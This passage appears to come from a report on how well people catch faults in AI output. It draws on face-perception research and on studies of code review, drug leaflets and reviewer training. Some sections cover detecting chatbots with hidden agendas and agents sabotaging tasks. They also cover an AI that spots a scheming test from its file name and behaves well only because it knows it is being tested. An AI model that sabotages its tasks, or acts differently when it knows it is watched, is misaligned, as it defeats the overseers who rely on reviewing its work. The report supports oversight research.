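| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
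| Fixed the defect after testing a relevant requirement | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code directly | 2 |

The largest group of failures came from general checking. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, but only 1 of 12 fixed another, in which the agent's code merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten o'clock and another starting then.

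Participants were more likely to fix a silent defect when they spent longer on it, averaging 10.8 minutes on those they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Part of that difference is the time it takes to make the fix. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who measured activity by keystrokes could mistake careful review for idleness.

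After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. More of their checks tested relevant requirements, and they were better at recognizing what the results meant, though they didn't check more often. Their confidence hardly changed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

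A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference needs confirmation. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described a habit of no longer thinking about the work after seeing the AI do a good job.

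The study does not report how often participants "corrected" code that was already sound, so some of the improvement after feedback could reflect greater suspicion. However, recognizing a specific defect takes more than suspicion.

Another way to reduce the harm from agents' mistakes is to give agents fewer chances to make them. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social-science research projects. When the agents worked without human approval, 72% of the projects contained a critical failure. The figure was 16% when fixed programs handled the data and calculations and a person had to approve the research question, the method and publication. The researchers did not measure how many faults those people caught, so the improvement doesn't show how skilled the reviewers were.

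### Who notices a biased dataset

Reviewers may also have to find faults in an AI's training data. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments with 769 people. Participants saw example photographs used to train an AI system to recognize emotions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so the AI could learn to associate race with emotion. Another version showed only white faces. Most participants said they noticed no bias. They tended to suspect a problem only after seeing the AI make more mistakes with one group than another.

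The third experiment included equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when Black faces represented unhappiness. They may have noticed the version that was unfavorable to their own group because it mattered more to them, or because they had met similar stereotypes before. The other-race effect doesn't seem to explain the result, because being better at telling Black faces apart should also have helped when the happy faces were Black and the sad faces white, where race and emotion were just as strongly linked.

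One of the sets in this experiment had no link between race and emotion. Comparing how often each group reported bias in that set would show whether Black participants were more sensitive to bias or more inclined to report it, but Penn State does not give those figures.

### Whether help from an AI closes the gap

If people miss faults because they lack knowledge, an AI might supply that knowledge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 420 lay people, using questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right on 68.9% of the main test questions, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer from a few people.

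The researchers then combined the two by using people's answers when the AI seemed unsure. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

On a set of 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. When people first saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. This help closed the gap, but mainly because people adopted the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. These figures imply about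 12 extra right answers, 8 of them on questions the AI had got right.

Participants who were shown two answers tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people instead read a full argument for each side, which seemed to help when the model was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people those the AI was least sure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. It made no difference to how well people detected deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously, which directed people away from the misbehavior they were supposed to report.

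The deception questions come closest in these studies to testing whether people can spot deliberate misbehavior. In conversations where a chatbot might have a hidden agenda, people were right 83% of the time and the AI 82%. On records of agents that might be sabotaging their task, people were right 42% of the time and the AI 58%. People noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine technical operations. These tests had only about 60 questions each, but they suggest that ordinary social experience helps people catch some kinds of misbehavior but not others.

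Other kinds of help have also had mixed results. In the 16-hour research experiment, half of the participants received AI-written lists of questions to investigate but were no more accurate than the rest. Specialists judged only about 40% of those questions likely to guide a non-expert usefully. In the EduPanel study, experts' average error, measured against reference scores, fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. But the experts were scoring the videos for the second time, and the AI's comments had influenced the reference scores.

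### Experts and non-experts on the same faults

Four of the studies provide enough information to estimate or look up both hit rates and false-alarm rates.

| Study | Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people without specialist knowledge | 38% | 18% | 0.6 |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 115 lay readers | 58% | 14% | 1.3 |
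| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |

The lay readers of medical advice have the highest d′ and the programmers one of the lowest, but this doesn't mean that lay people are better reviewers than professionals, because wrong advice about heartburn may be easier to spot than a subtle error in a line of code. To measure the benefit of expertise, a study has to give experts and non-experts the same faults.

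Dissanayake and colleagues come closest to doing this. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The participants rated their own skill, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the advantage from skill is very uncertain.

Kaufman and colleagues also compared people on the same material, but found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or use of AI predicted accuracy. The two results may differ because the agent's supervisors had to think of a revealing test and fix the code, which probably takes more skill than judging a single line. The difference could also be due to chance.

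Vinas and colleagues tested physicians on the kind of error they had earlier given to lay people and found little difference between the groups, but the two groups took part in separate studies. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people with some legal or medical experience were not significantly more accurate, though the researchers had set out to test non-experts. The Greek study compared teachers with different qualifications but included no one from outside teaching.

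*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) suggests that different experts also look for different faults. When its authors sorted the errors in an AI system's answers about research papers, a software developer focused on whether the system had extracted information correctly, while specialists in the subject were more concerned with scholarly quality and consistency. All ten specialists who later evaluated such answers found incorrect ones. In one case, the AI had compared older and newer studies in general terms but missed the main advance in method. Five worried that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts, but the study did not test whether non-experts would notice them.

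## Does the comparison with faces hold? The argument premise by premise

The comparison between reviewers and people looking at other-race faces rests on four premises:

1. Unfamiliarity with a category lowers sensitivity to differences within it.
2. Spotting subtle misbehavior depends on such differences.
3. A reviewer outside their field stands to AI outputs as an observer stands to other-race faces.
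4. Training with feedback repairs the loss where contact does not.

If the first three premises are true, reviewers outside their field miss more subtle misbehavior than specialists do. If the fourth is also true, organizations should match reviewers to the subject or train them.

### Unfamiliarity and sensitivity

The experiments with birds and invented races best support the first premise. In both, people did better with a category whose members they had learned to name than with one they had only sorted. Neither experiment involved real races or their social history, so the premise doesn't depend on whatever is special about race.

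Unfamiliarity doesn't always lower sensitivity. White British participants matched Black and white faces equally well, and experience with Python did not predict how well programmers judged AI-written assertions. The Python result is weaker evidence against the premise than the face-matching result, because all the programmers knew some Python, so the study didn't test people who have never written code. Unfamiliarity probably does lower sensitivity in most categories, but researchers have to measure by how much for each kind of material.

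### Recognizing a face and finding a fault

In most face experiments, participants judge whether two pictures show the same person, or whether they have seen a face before. A reviewer instead has to decide whether something is wrong. Someone who can't tell two strangers apart would still notice if one of them had no nose. If finding faults is like noticing a missing nose, the other-race effect is irrelevant to reviewing.

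*Impaired configural processing for other-race faces revealed by the Thatcher illusion* (Utz and Carbon, 2026) provides a test. In the Thatcher illusion, turning the eyes and mouth upside down within a face makes it look grotesque, but the change is hard to see when the whole picture is upside down. Utz and Carbon showed 27 students in Germany, who had little or no contact with Black people, normal and altered photographs of eight white and eight Black faces at seven angles, and asked whether each face looked grotesque.

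Calling an altered face grotesque counts as a hit, and calling a normal one grotesque counts as a false alarm. The average rates give these approximate values:

| Faces | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, upright | 97.8% | 7.2% | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| Black, upright | 74.9% | 1.4% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| White, upside down | 72.9% | 14.8% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Black, upside down | 49.9% | 27.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

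By the same calculation, sensitivity was lower for Black faces at both of these angles and at the five in between. Unfamiliarity may therefore make people worse at noticing that something is wrong with a face, as well as at recognizing whose it is.

But most of the gap in hits for upright faces arose because the students were less ready to call Black faces grotesque. If they had been as ready to do so as with white faces, they would have caught about 96% of the altered Black faces instead of 75%, and called about 12% of the normal ones grotesque. They may have felt uncomfortable calling a Black person's face grotesque. The study also had no Black participants, so it can't rule out that the alterations were harder to see in the Black faces. Utz and Carbon warn that noticing such distortions and recognizing people may be only weakly related skills.

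In *Hyper-realistic face masks*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017) tested something closer to deception. They used silicone masks of a kind that once let a young Asian man board a flight from Hong Kong to Canada disguised as an elderly white man. Participants rated 20 photographs of Western faces, one of which showed a mask. When asked if they had noticed anything unusual, none of the 60 British or 60 Japanese participants mentioned a mask. When the researchers told them to look for one, 70% of the British participants picked it out, and fewer than half of the Japanese participants did.

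In another experiment, the researchers stopped 407 passers-by at universities in the two countries and asked them about a man sitting on a bench. People were more likely to guess that he was wearing a realistic mask if he was of a different race from them, whether or not he was wearing one. From five meters away, 22.5% mistook a real other-race face for a mask, compared with 2.5% for own-race faces.

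The German students raised fewer alarms about unfamiliar faces, and the passers-by raised more. The premises therefore support only the conclusion that reviewers outside their field catch fewer faults for the same number of false alarms. These reviewers may not miss more faults overall, because a reviewer with low sensitivity can avoid misses by flagging more of everything.

### Three faults in a drug leaflet

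Faces also differ from most AI output because a picture of a face shows everything relevant to judging it. Suppose an AI writes a patient leaflet for ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, and makes three mistakes. It gives the daily dose as 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg. It cites a trial that never took place. It correctly warns people who have had a swollen face or throat from similar drugs not to take ramipril, but it doesn't warn pregnant women, whose babies the drug can harm.

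| Fault | Does a pharmacist see it at a glance? | Could a layperson find it by checking? | Does anything on the page prompt the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high | Probably | Yes, against the official leaflet | Only for someone who knows the usual dose |
| Invented citation | No | Yes, by searching for the trial | The citation shows what to search for, but looks normal |
| Missing patient group | Perhaps, by going through the usual groups from memory | Yes, against the official leaflet | No |

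The wrong dose is the fault most like a face, because it differs from a correct dose in one small detail and a trained person sees that it is wrong. But a glance is not always enough. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a study from Saudi Arabia, found that pharmacists detected most errors by checking prescriptions against reference works, and often recalculated the dose from the child's weight. At 7.5 mg per kilogram, for example, a child weighing 10 kg needs 75 mg and one weighing 30 kg needs 225 mg, so neither amount looks wrong in itself.

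A pharmacist has little advantage in judging the citation, because an invented trial can have as plausible a title as a real one. Knowing that AI systems sometimes make up references would help more than knowing about ramipril.

The missing group is the hardest to notice, because every word of the warning is true. For example, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), reported in March that leaflets in some packs of the cancer drug Onkotrone lacked up-to-date information on how long women need contraception after stopping treatment. A patient could not have discovered this from the leaflet alone.

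Specialists miss such faults too, even when they can compare the text with a complete version. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rewrite 20 guides to injectable medicines used in British hospitals. Three intensive-care pharmacists then compared the new versions with the originals. At least one of them reported an omission in 30 of the 153 sections, but all three agreed on only 8. If all 30 omissions were real, the pharmacists found 60% of them on average. At least one pharmacist reported a change in meaning in 18 sections, and on the same assumption they found 37% of those changes on average. These percentages are too high if there were faults that none of the three found, and too low if some of the reports were mistaken.

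Omissions were also the most common fault in that study. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, which examined chatbots' answers about bruised lungs, likewise found more omissions than hallucinations. The hallucinations, which included unsupported doses and references to nonexistent guidelines, made up 25% of the deficiencies.

The second premise therefore fits the wrong dose well but the other two faults poorly. One could defend the premise by counting a missing warning as a difference between this leaflet and a complete one. That would make it true almost by definition, and research on how people see faces would no longer help explain how people find the fault.

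### Missing knowledge or missing perception

The third premise has some support. A layperson reading about "basilar ganglia" and a person looking at an other-race face can each identify the category but miss the detail that matters. In terms of face space, both lack a dimension that would separate similar items.

However, the two failures have different causes. Someone who confuses two other-race faces has all the information in view but lacks the skill to use it. A layperson can see that the leaflet says 25 mg but doesn't know that this is too much. One sentence stating the maximum dose would solve the layperson's problem, but no one has found a similarly brief instruction that stops people from confusing other-race faces.

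MHRA's *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* of April 2026 describes an unusually pure case of missing knowledge. Some cartons of Hiprex tablets gave the strength as 1 g in print but 1 mg in Braille, a thousandfold difference. A pharmacist who doesn't read Braille wouldn't notice the error by feeling the dots, and a blind patient couldn't see that the print contradicted the Braille. The regulator saw no risk of a wrong dose because the tablets come in only one strength.

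In the experiments by Sanders and colleagues, much of what looked like an other-race effect may have come from whether participants had heard of hyper-realistic masks. Of the 60 British participants, 38 knew that such masks existed, compared with 3 of the 60 Japanese participants. Among the British, 79% of those who knew picked out the right photograph, compared with 55% of those who didn't. Among the Japanese participants who didn't know, 47% picked it out, and with groups this small, chance could easily explain the gap between 47% and 55%.

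A defender of the comparison can reply that perception and knowledge are hard to separate. Novices learned to sort chicks by sex after a minute of instruction about a tiny bead, although the task looks like a test of perception. But a beginner can't learn from a sentence how crooked a healthy spine usually is. The third premise is plausible for X-rays and other images but much less plausible for text. Code is probably in between, since programmers have to recognize familiar patterns as well as know the rules. Researchers could test whether reviewers lack knowledge by giving them the missing fact and measuring d′ again. If d′ rises immediately, they lacked knowledge.

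### Time to read and look things up

People usually take in a face within a second, but a reviewer may have an hour and a search engine, and the extra time might make up for a weakness in quick perception. Programmers who fixed an agent's silent defects did spend almost twice as long on them as those who didn't.

But extra time helps only if something makes the reader suspicious, and readers can overlook errors that contradict what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, the psychologists who discovered this illusion warned participants that some questions might be distorted, but they still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the distorted ones. They also accepted 26.5% of true-or-false statements that had the wrong name at the beginning.

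Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested graduate students in biology and history with questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners had searched for oil, though they were looking for gold. The students caught more errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined.

Reading therefore protects reviewers less than the objection implies. The illusion is still poor evidence that reading works like face perception, because these readers had the knowledge and failed to use it. The illusion suggests that assigning reviewers who know the subject will reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

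### Experts and the gorilla

Expertise might even hide some faults, but the famous example doesn't show that it does. In an experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), radiologists searched CT scans of lungs for nodules, small lumps that can be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla near a nodule in a few of the images. Robson and Tangen (2023) recount in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* that only 4 of the 24 radiologists noticed it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible while attending to something else. The radiologists did no worse than the people without medical training, none of whom noticed the gorilla.

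Robson and Tangen's own experiment comes closer to showing that. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. For half of each group, the last pair included a print with a large gorilla blended into it as thickened ridges. Two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices, although the analysts looked at the pair for 108 seconds on average and the novices for 55. Ridges get thicker when a finger presses harder, so analysts learn to ignore their thickness.

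The other participants examined a print with a small gorilla near the edge. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, which is not a significant difference. The result for the large gorilla is also fragile, because it is no longer significant if one counts only people who mentioned the gorilla before the researchers asked about it, and because the analysts were about 20 years older than the novices.

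*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On average, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed an unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Expertise doesn't seem to reliably increase or reduce this kind of blindness.

Spotting a gorilla is also not part of a fingerprint analyst's job. At that job, the analysts made the correct decision 93% of the time, compared with 69% for novices. Some radiology experiments have used unexpected findings that do matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews these experiments and adds that noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others.

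Experienced reviewers could have a similar blind spot in places they have learned not to look. For instance, many programmers skip automatically generated files when they review a change. If a coding agent altered a setting in one of those files, a novice who read everything might be more likely to notice. The first premise therefore needs a qualification. Expertise makes people more sensitive to the differences that usually matter in a field, but it may make them less likely to notice others.

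### Alien mistakes

Specialists learn what to look for mostly from human mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this may prepare them poorly for reviewing AI agents that do AI safety research. They think agents will probably make "alien" mistakes, which don't resemble human ones, because agents' "cognitive architecture" is fundamentally different from ours. Reviewers may struggle to find these mistakes even if they would be easy to correct.

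Their example is an agent that designs a test of whether another AI is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. The agent saves the test in a file called scheming_test.py. If the AI under test sees the file name, it may realize what the test is for and behave well, which would make the result worthless. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to check the file name.

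The argument is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often AI mistakes are alien or how often reviewers miss them. Many known AI mistakes look quite human. In the guides that Jones and colleagues studied, "mg/mL" became "mg" and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) became "hypertension" (high blood pressure), which are mistakes a human typist could make. Each change in meaning went unreported by at least one of the three pharmacists, so ordinary-looking errors can get past specialists too.

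The best evidence for the claim comes from people judging whether an AI made something. A lifetime of looking at real faces led people to mistake AI-made faces for real ones, and English teachers often took good machine translations for human work. Experience with human material seems to have taught them the wrong cues. But neither task involved looking for errors. A direct test would plant equally serious human and AI errors in the same documents. If AI errors are alien in the relevant sense, specialists should have a smaller advantage over laypeople in finding them than in finding human errors. That result would weaken the case for choosing reviewers by their subject expertise.

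Bowkis and colleagues give another argument that doesn't depend on AI being alien. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which discourages the errors people notice but not the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore ones that reviewers tend to overlook, and they may become harder to spot as training continues.

### What training can repair

Research on face matching gives the fourth premise good support. Feedback on every decision improved accuracy within minutes, while passport officers with years of experience were no better than newer ones. But "repairs" is too strong, because the feedback experiment didn't test other-race faces, and individuation training had only a small and uncertain advantage over simple sorting. Contact can also be enough when the material comes with correct labels, as it did for people who became very good at recognizing AI text by using AI for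 their own writing.

A more worrying objection is that adults may be too old to learn. McKone and colleagues found that contact with people of another race improved recognition of their faces only if it happened in childhood. The Malaysian results are compatible with this, since Malaysians mix less with other races as children than as adults, according to evidence cited by Wong and colleagues. If all perceptual learning worked this way, training reviewers would do little good.

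McKone and colleagues believe that the childhood window exists for faces and language because both are important for social communication. Other things people see every day don't follow the same pattern. Babies can't tell strollers apart, for example, unless someone trains them with feedback. Reviewing, like reading, is probably a skill that adults can learn. If faces are special, the comparison with reviewing is also weaker, and the finding that contact in adulthood doesn't improve face recognition is weaker evidence that adults can't learn to review through exposure.

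Reviewers' training could also go out of date. The features that distinguish people's faces will be much the same in ten years, but AI companies replace their models every few months. One experienced reader of AI text missed most AI-written articles when they came from a different model. If developers train new models on reviewers' decisions, a cue may stop working because reviewers have learned it.

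This objection applies mainly to familiarity with AI output. A daily dose of 25 mg of ramipril is too high whichever model recommends it, so knowledge of the subject should stay useful longer than knowledge of how a particular model behaves. A specialist may still need to learn where a new model tends to go wrong.

Even if all four premises were true, overseers would have options besides matching and training. A layperson can find the wrong dose and the missing warning in the ramipril leaflet by comparing it line by line with the official one, and can search for the trial. Neither check requires getting better at telling sound leaflets from faulty ones by eye.

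## Choosing and training reviewers

An organization that relies on human review has to decide who should review, how many people should look at each output, and how to train and test them. Some outputs don't need a specialist, because a layperson can check them against an official version, as with a drug leaflet. A new diagnosis or an original program has no such version. Few researchers have tested ways to choose and train people for this work, so organizations also have to rely on studies of people who match faces or read medical scans.

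### Subject, language and culture

Knowledge of the subject is a sensible first requirement for reviewers, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. More skilled programmers seemed to be better at supervising a coding agent, but not at judging AI-written assertions. The graduate students noticed more mistakes in questions from their own field, but this evidence is indirect because their task didn't involve AI.

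The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that it may take expertise in radiology to oversee a system that reads MRI scans, or in finance to oversee one that scores mortgage applicants. But it also cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. Employers should therefore use qualifications to shortlist reviewers, then test them.

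A company that reviews a chatbot's answers in Kazakh needs someone who reads Kazakh, but it is less clear whether that person should be a native speaker who knows the country. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers can't assess some risks without cultural knowledge, and the people who spotted AI text in nine languages relied partly on such knowledge. But they were all native speakers, so the experiment can't show how much worse a fluent foreigner would have done. For now, the case for preferring local reviewers for jokes, insults and religious customs is based on inference. It is weaker for invoices, where the likely faults are wrong numbers.

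### Tested ability and years of service

In the experiment by White and colleagues, the Australian Passport Office's specialists were far better than its ordinary staff at checking the suggestions of face-recognition software. This is direct evidence about human oversight of AI, although it dates from 2015. However, nobody published how the office selected, trained and motivated the specialists.

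In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of selection alone. They gave 114 students a simulation of the same work. For each of 80 passport applications, students compared the applicant's photograph with four similar faces that software had found, and decided whether any showed the same person. The students also took two standard face tests and rated their own ability with faces. A week later, they checked another 80 applications with different photographs.

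Students who scored at least one standard deviation above average on the first day's tests were right 77.9% of the time in the second week, compared with 70.5% for all students. They caught slightly more matches (78.1% against 74.5%) and raised far fewer false alarms (13.1% against 20.8%). After seeing how much passport officers varied, White and colleagues had expected selection to bring an "immediate and sizeable benefit". Balsdon's group called the gain surprisingly modest, and many of the selected students scored below average in the second week.

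The best predictor of a student's score was their score on the same task a week earlier, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlations for the standard face tests were 0.41 and 0.46. An employer could therefore give candidates a sample of the outputs they would review, with known faults in half of them, and compare the candidates' d′. At a correlation of 0.60, the expected second score of someone one standard deviation above average on the first test is only about 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a second test is worthwhile before a permanent appointment.

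Students' ratings of their own ability predicted their later scores about as well as one of the standard tests did. But *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* cites several studies in which people had little insight into their skill with faces. Job applicants also have a reason to exaggerate, so self-ratings are a poor basis for hiring.

Experience doesn't reliably predict accuracy. Years of service didn't predict passport officers' accuracy, and *Unity Is Intelligence* reports no significant link between experience and accuracy among people reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. But *Statistical evaluation of reader variability in assessing the diagnostic performance* reports that more experienced readers were generally more accurate with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to scan tissue. None of these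 people were looking for faults in AI output, so an employer can't tell from these results whether experience would help with that task.

### Two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each flag 60% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, like the newcomer in the earlier worked example, and their mistakes are independent. If a flag from either reviewer is enough, the pair misses a fault only when both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they catch 84% of faults. But they also flag 36% of sound outputs, because both approve a sound output only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.

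A single newcomer could catch 84% of faults by flagging outputs more readily, but would then also flag about 46% of sound outputs. Adding a second reviewer therefore improves the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, as well as making flags more likely. Other rules for combining the same two reviewers' judgments give different results.

| Rule | Faults caught | Sound outputs flagged | d′ | Reviews per output |
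|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Either of two may raise the alarm | 84% | 36% | 1.4 | 2 |
| Both must raise the alarm | 36% | 4% | 1.4 | 2 |
| A third decides when two disagree | 65% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* suggests a rule like the last one for reading mammograms, because specialists' time is expensive. Two radiologists would judge each image independently, and others would join only if the two disagreed. In the example, the two reviewers disagree about roughly a third of outputs, so this rule costs much less than having three people review everything. Letting either reviewer flag a fault alone is better when a second look is cheap and a missed fault is dangerous.

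The experiment by Balsdon and colleagues supports pooling more directly, since their students were checking software's suggestions. Averaging the ratings of three randomly chosen students raised the area under the curve (0.5 for guessing) from 0.873 for individuals to 0.941. With three students selected for high test scores, it was 0.963. Pooling helped more than selection, and combining them helped more than either alone. Averaging the ratings of more than eight people brought little further improvement.

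The arithmetic applies only if reviewers judge separately. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", the rule that a second person must check an important decision. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision, which allows reflection but may bias the second judgment. In the other, both people decide without seeing each other's answer.

An employer with only one reviewer can ask that person to judge the same output again later. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that combining one observer's repeated decisions improved face matching. Extending this result to AI review is an inference, and a second reading could only reduce careless mistakes. It wouldn't help a reviewer who misses a wrong dose of ramipril because they don't know the right one.

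### Shared blind spots

In practice, two reviewers often miss the same faults. Suppose neither can see 30% of the faults, perhaps because neither knows that ramipril can harm an unborn baby. If each still catches 60% of all faults, each catches six out of seven of the rest. Together they catch nearly all of the rest, which is about 69% of the total, compared with 84% if their misses were independent. A hundred reviewers with the same blind spot could not get above 70%.

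In *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology*, pathologists looked for dividing cells in images of meningiomas, tumors in the membranes around the brain. One pathologist found 66.7% of these cells on average, groups of three found 69.9%, and groups of 37 found only 72.4%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a majority of three would have found about 74%, and a majority of 37 nearly all of them. Pooling was much better at removing false alarms, raising the share of reported cells that really were dividing from 75.0% for individuals to 89.7% for groups of three. The pathologists evidently raised different false alarms but overlooked many of the same cells.

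Mixed backgrounds may reduce this problem. Suppose half the faults in a set of leaflets are wrong doses and half are invented citations. A pharmacist catches 90% of the wrong doses and 30% of the citations, while an AI specialist catches 30% of the wrong doses and 90% of the citations. Each catches 60% overall. If reviewers work independently, two such pharmacists catch 99% of the wrong doses but only 51% of the citations, or 75% of all faults. A pharmacist and an AI specialist catch 93% of both kinds. This is higher than the 84% they would catch if their mistakes were unrelated, because each is strong where the other is weak.

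These figures are invented, and the evidence for mixing is weak. Balsdon and colleagues checked whether some teams of three did consistently better than their members' own scores would predict. Some did when the researchers counted correct answers, but not when they measured d′. The researchers think averaging balanced people who said "match" too readily against people who said it too rarely. This doesn't support the idea that good teams contain people who notice different things. However, the participants were all students doing the same task, and they probably differed much less than a pharmacist and an AI specialist would.

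Pooling reviewers' judgments can also be harmful when their skill varies widely. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that groups reading X-rays of the lower spine beat their average member, but did worse than their best member when skill varied a lot. If tests show that one reviewer is far better than the others, that person's judgment should count for more.

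When no cardiologist is available to review an AI's answers, several general practitioners might be a reasonable substitute. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of nonspecialists diagnosed written cases better than individual specialists did, even when the cases matched the specialist's field. The participants were not checking an AI's answers, however. They also all had medical training, so the result doesn't justify using laypeople instead.

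### A training program

The evidence that training improves AI review is encouraging but limited. Feedback seemed to help people supervise a coding agent, but the clearest gains from training were in recognizing AI-generated text, not in finding faults. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent. Most of the program below is therefore inferred from experiments with faces and birds.

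A hospital that wants pharmacists to review AI-written leaflets could begin by collecting real faults from its AI system's leaflets. Two specialists should agree that each one is a fault. For every faulty leaflet, the hospital needs a sound one that looks similar. For example, it could pair a leaflet that gives a tenfold overdose with one that gives an unusually high dose that is correct for the patient. Otherwise, trainees could score well by flagging every large number.

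Trainees would judge one leaflet at a time and say how confident they were, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. They would then immediately see the right answer and the reason for it, with the leaflet still on the screen. The leaflets should cover many drugs, layouts and kinds of fault, so that trainees don't just learn to recognize particular examples. Omissions are especially important to include, because nothing on the page points to them.

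The confidence ratings show trainees when they are overconfident. Someone who is right on 70% of the leaflets they felt 95% sure about should ask for help more often. The ratings can also help the hospital combine judgments. In *Unity Is Intelligence*, more confident electrocardiogram readers tended to be more accurate, and the best way to pool their answers took confidence into account. The hospital would have to check that this holds for its own reviewers, since the programmers who judged AI-written assertions were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

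The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which exposure to failures reduced automation bias. It also recommends explaining to reviewers how the system works, what they may do about a fault, and whether misses or false alarms are worse. Where time allows, reviewers could record their own judgment before seeing the system's answer. For instance, a pharmacist might list the necessary warnings before opening the leaflet, which could make a missing one easier to notice.

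The hospital should end the training with a test on leaflets not used in it, including some about unfamiliar drugs, and repeat the test with new leaflets a few months later. If half the pharmacists start the program later, they can take the same tests before their training and serve as a comparison group. Asking trainees whether they feel more accurate would not be enough, since most people who took an ineffective face-matching course believed it had worked.

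When the model changes, the hospital should retest its reviewers before deciding whether to retrain them. It could have specialists closely examine a sample of the new model's leaflets, then test reviewers on the faults the specialists find. It should retrain the reviewers if their d′ has clearly fallen or if the new model makes a kind of mistake that the original training did not cover. Waiting for complaints is risky, since even an experienced reader missed most AI-written articles after a change of model.

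### What seeded errors can show

Suppose the hospital plants 50 known errors and a pharmacist catches 40. The observed hit rate is 80%, but another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different result. With p as the observed rate and n as the number of errors, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

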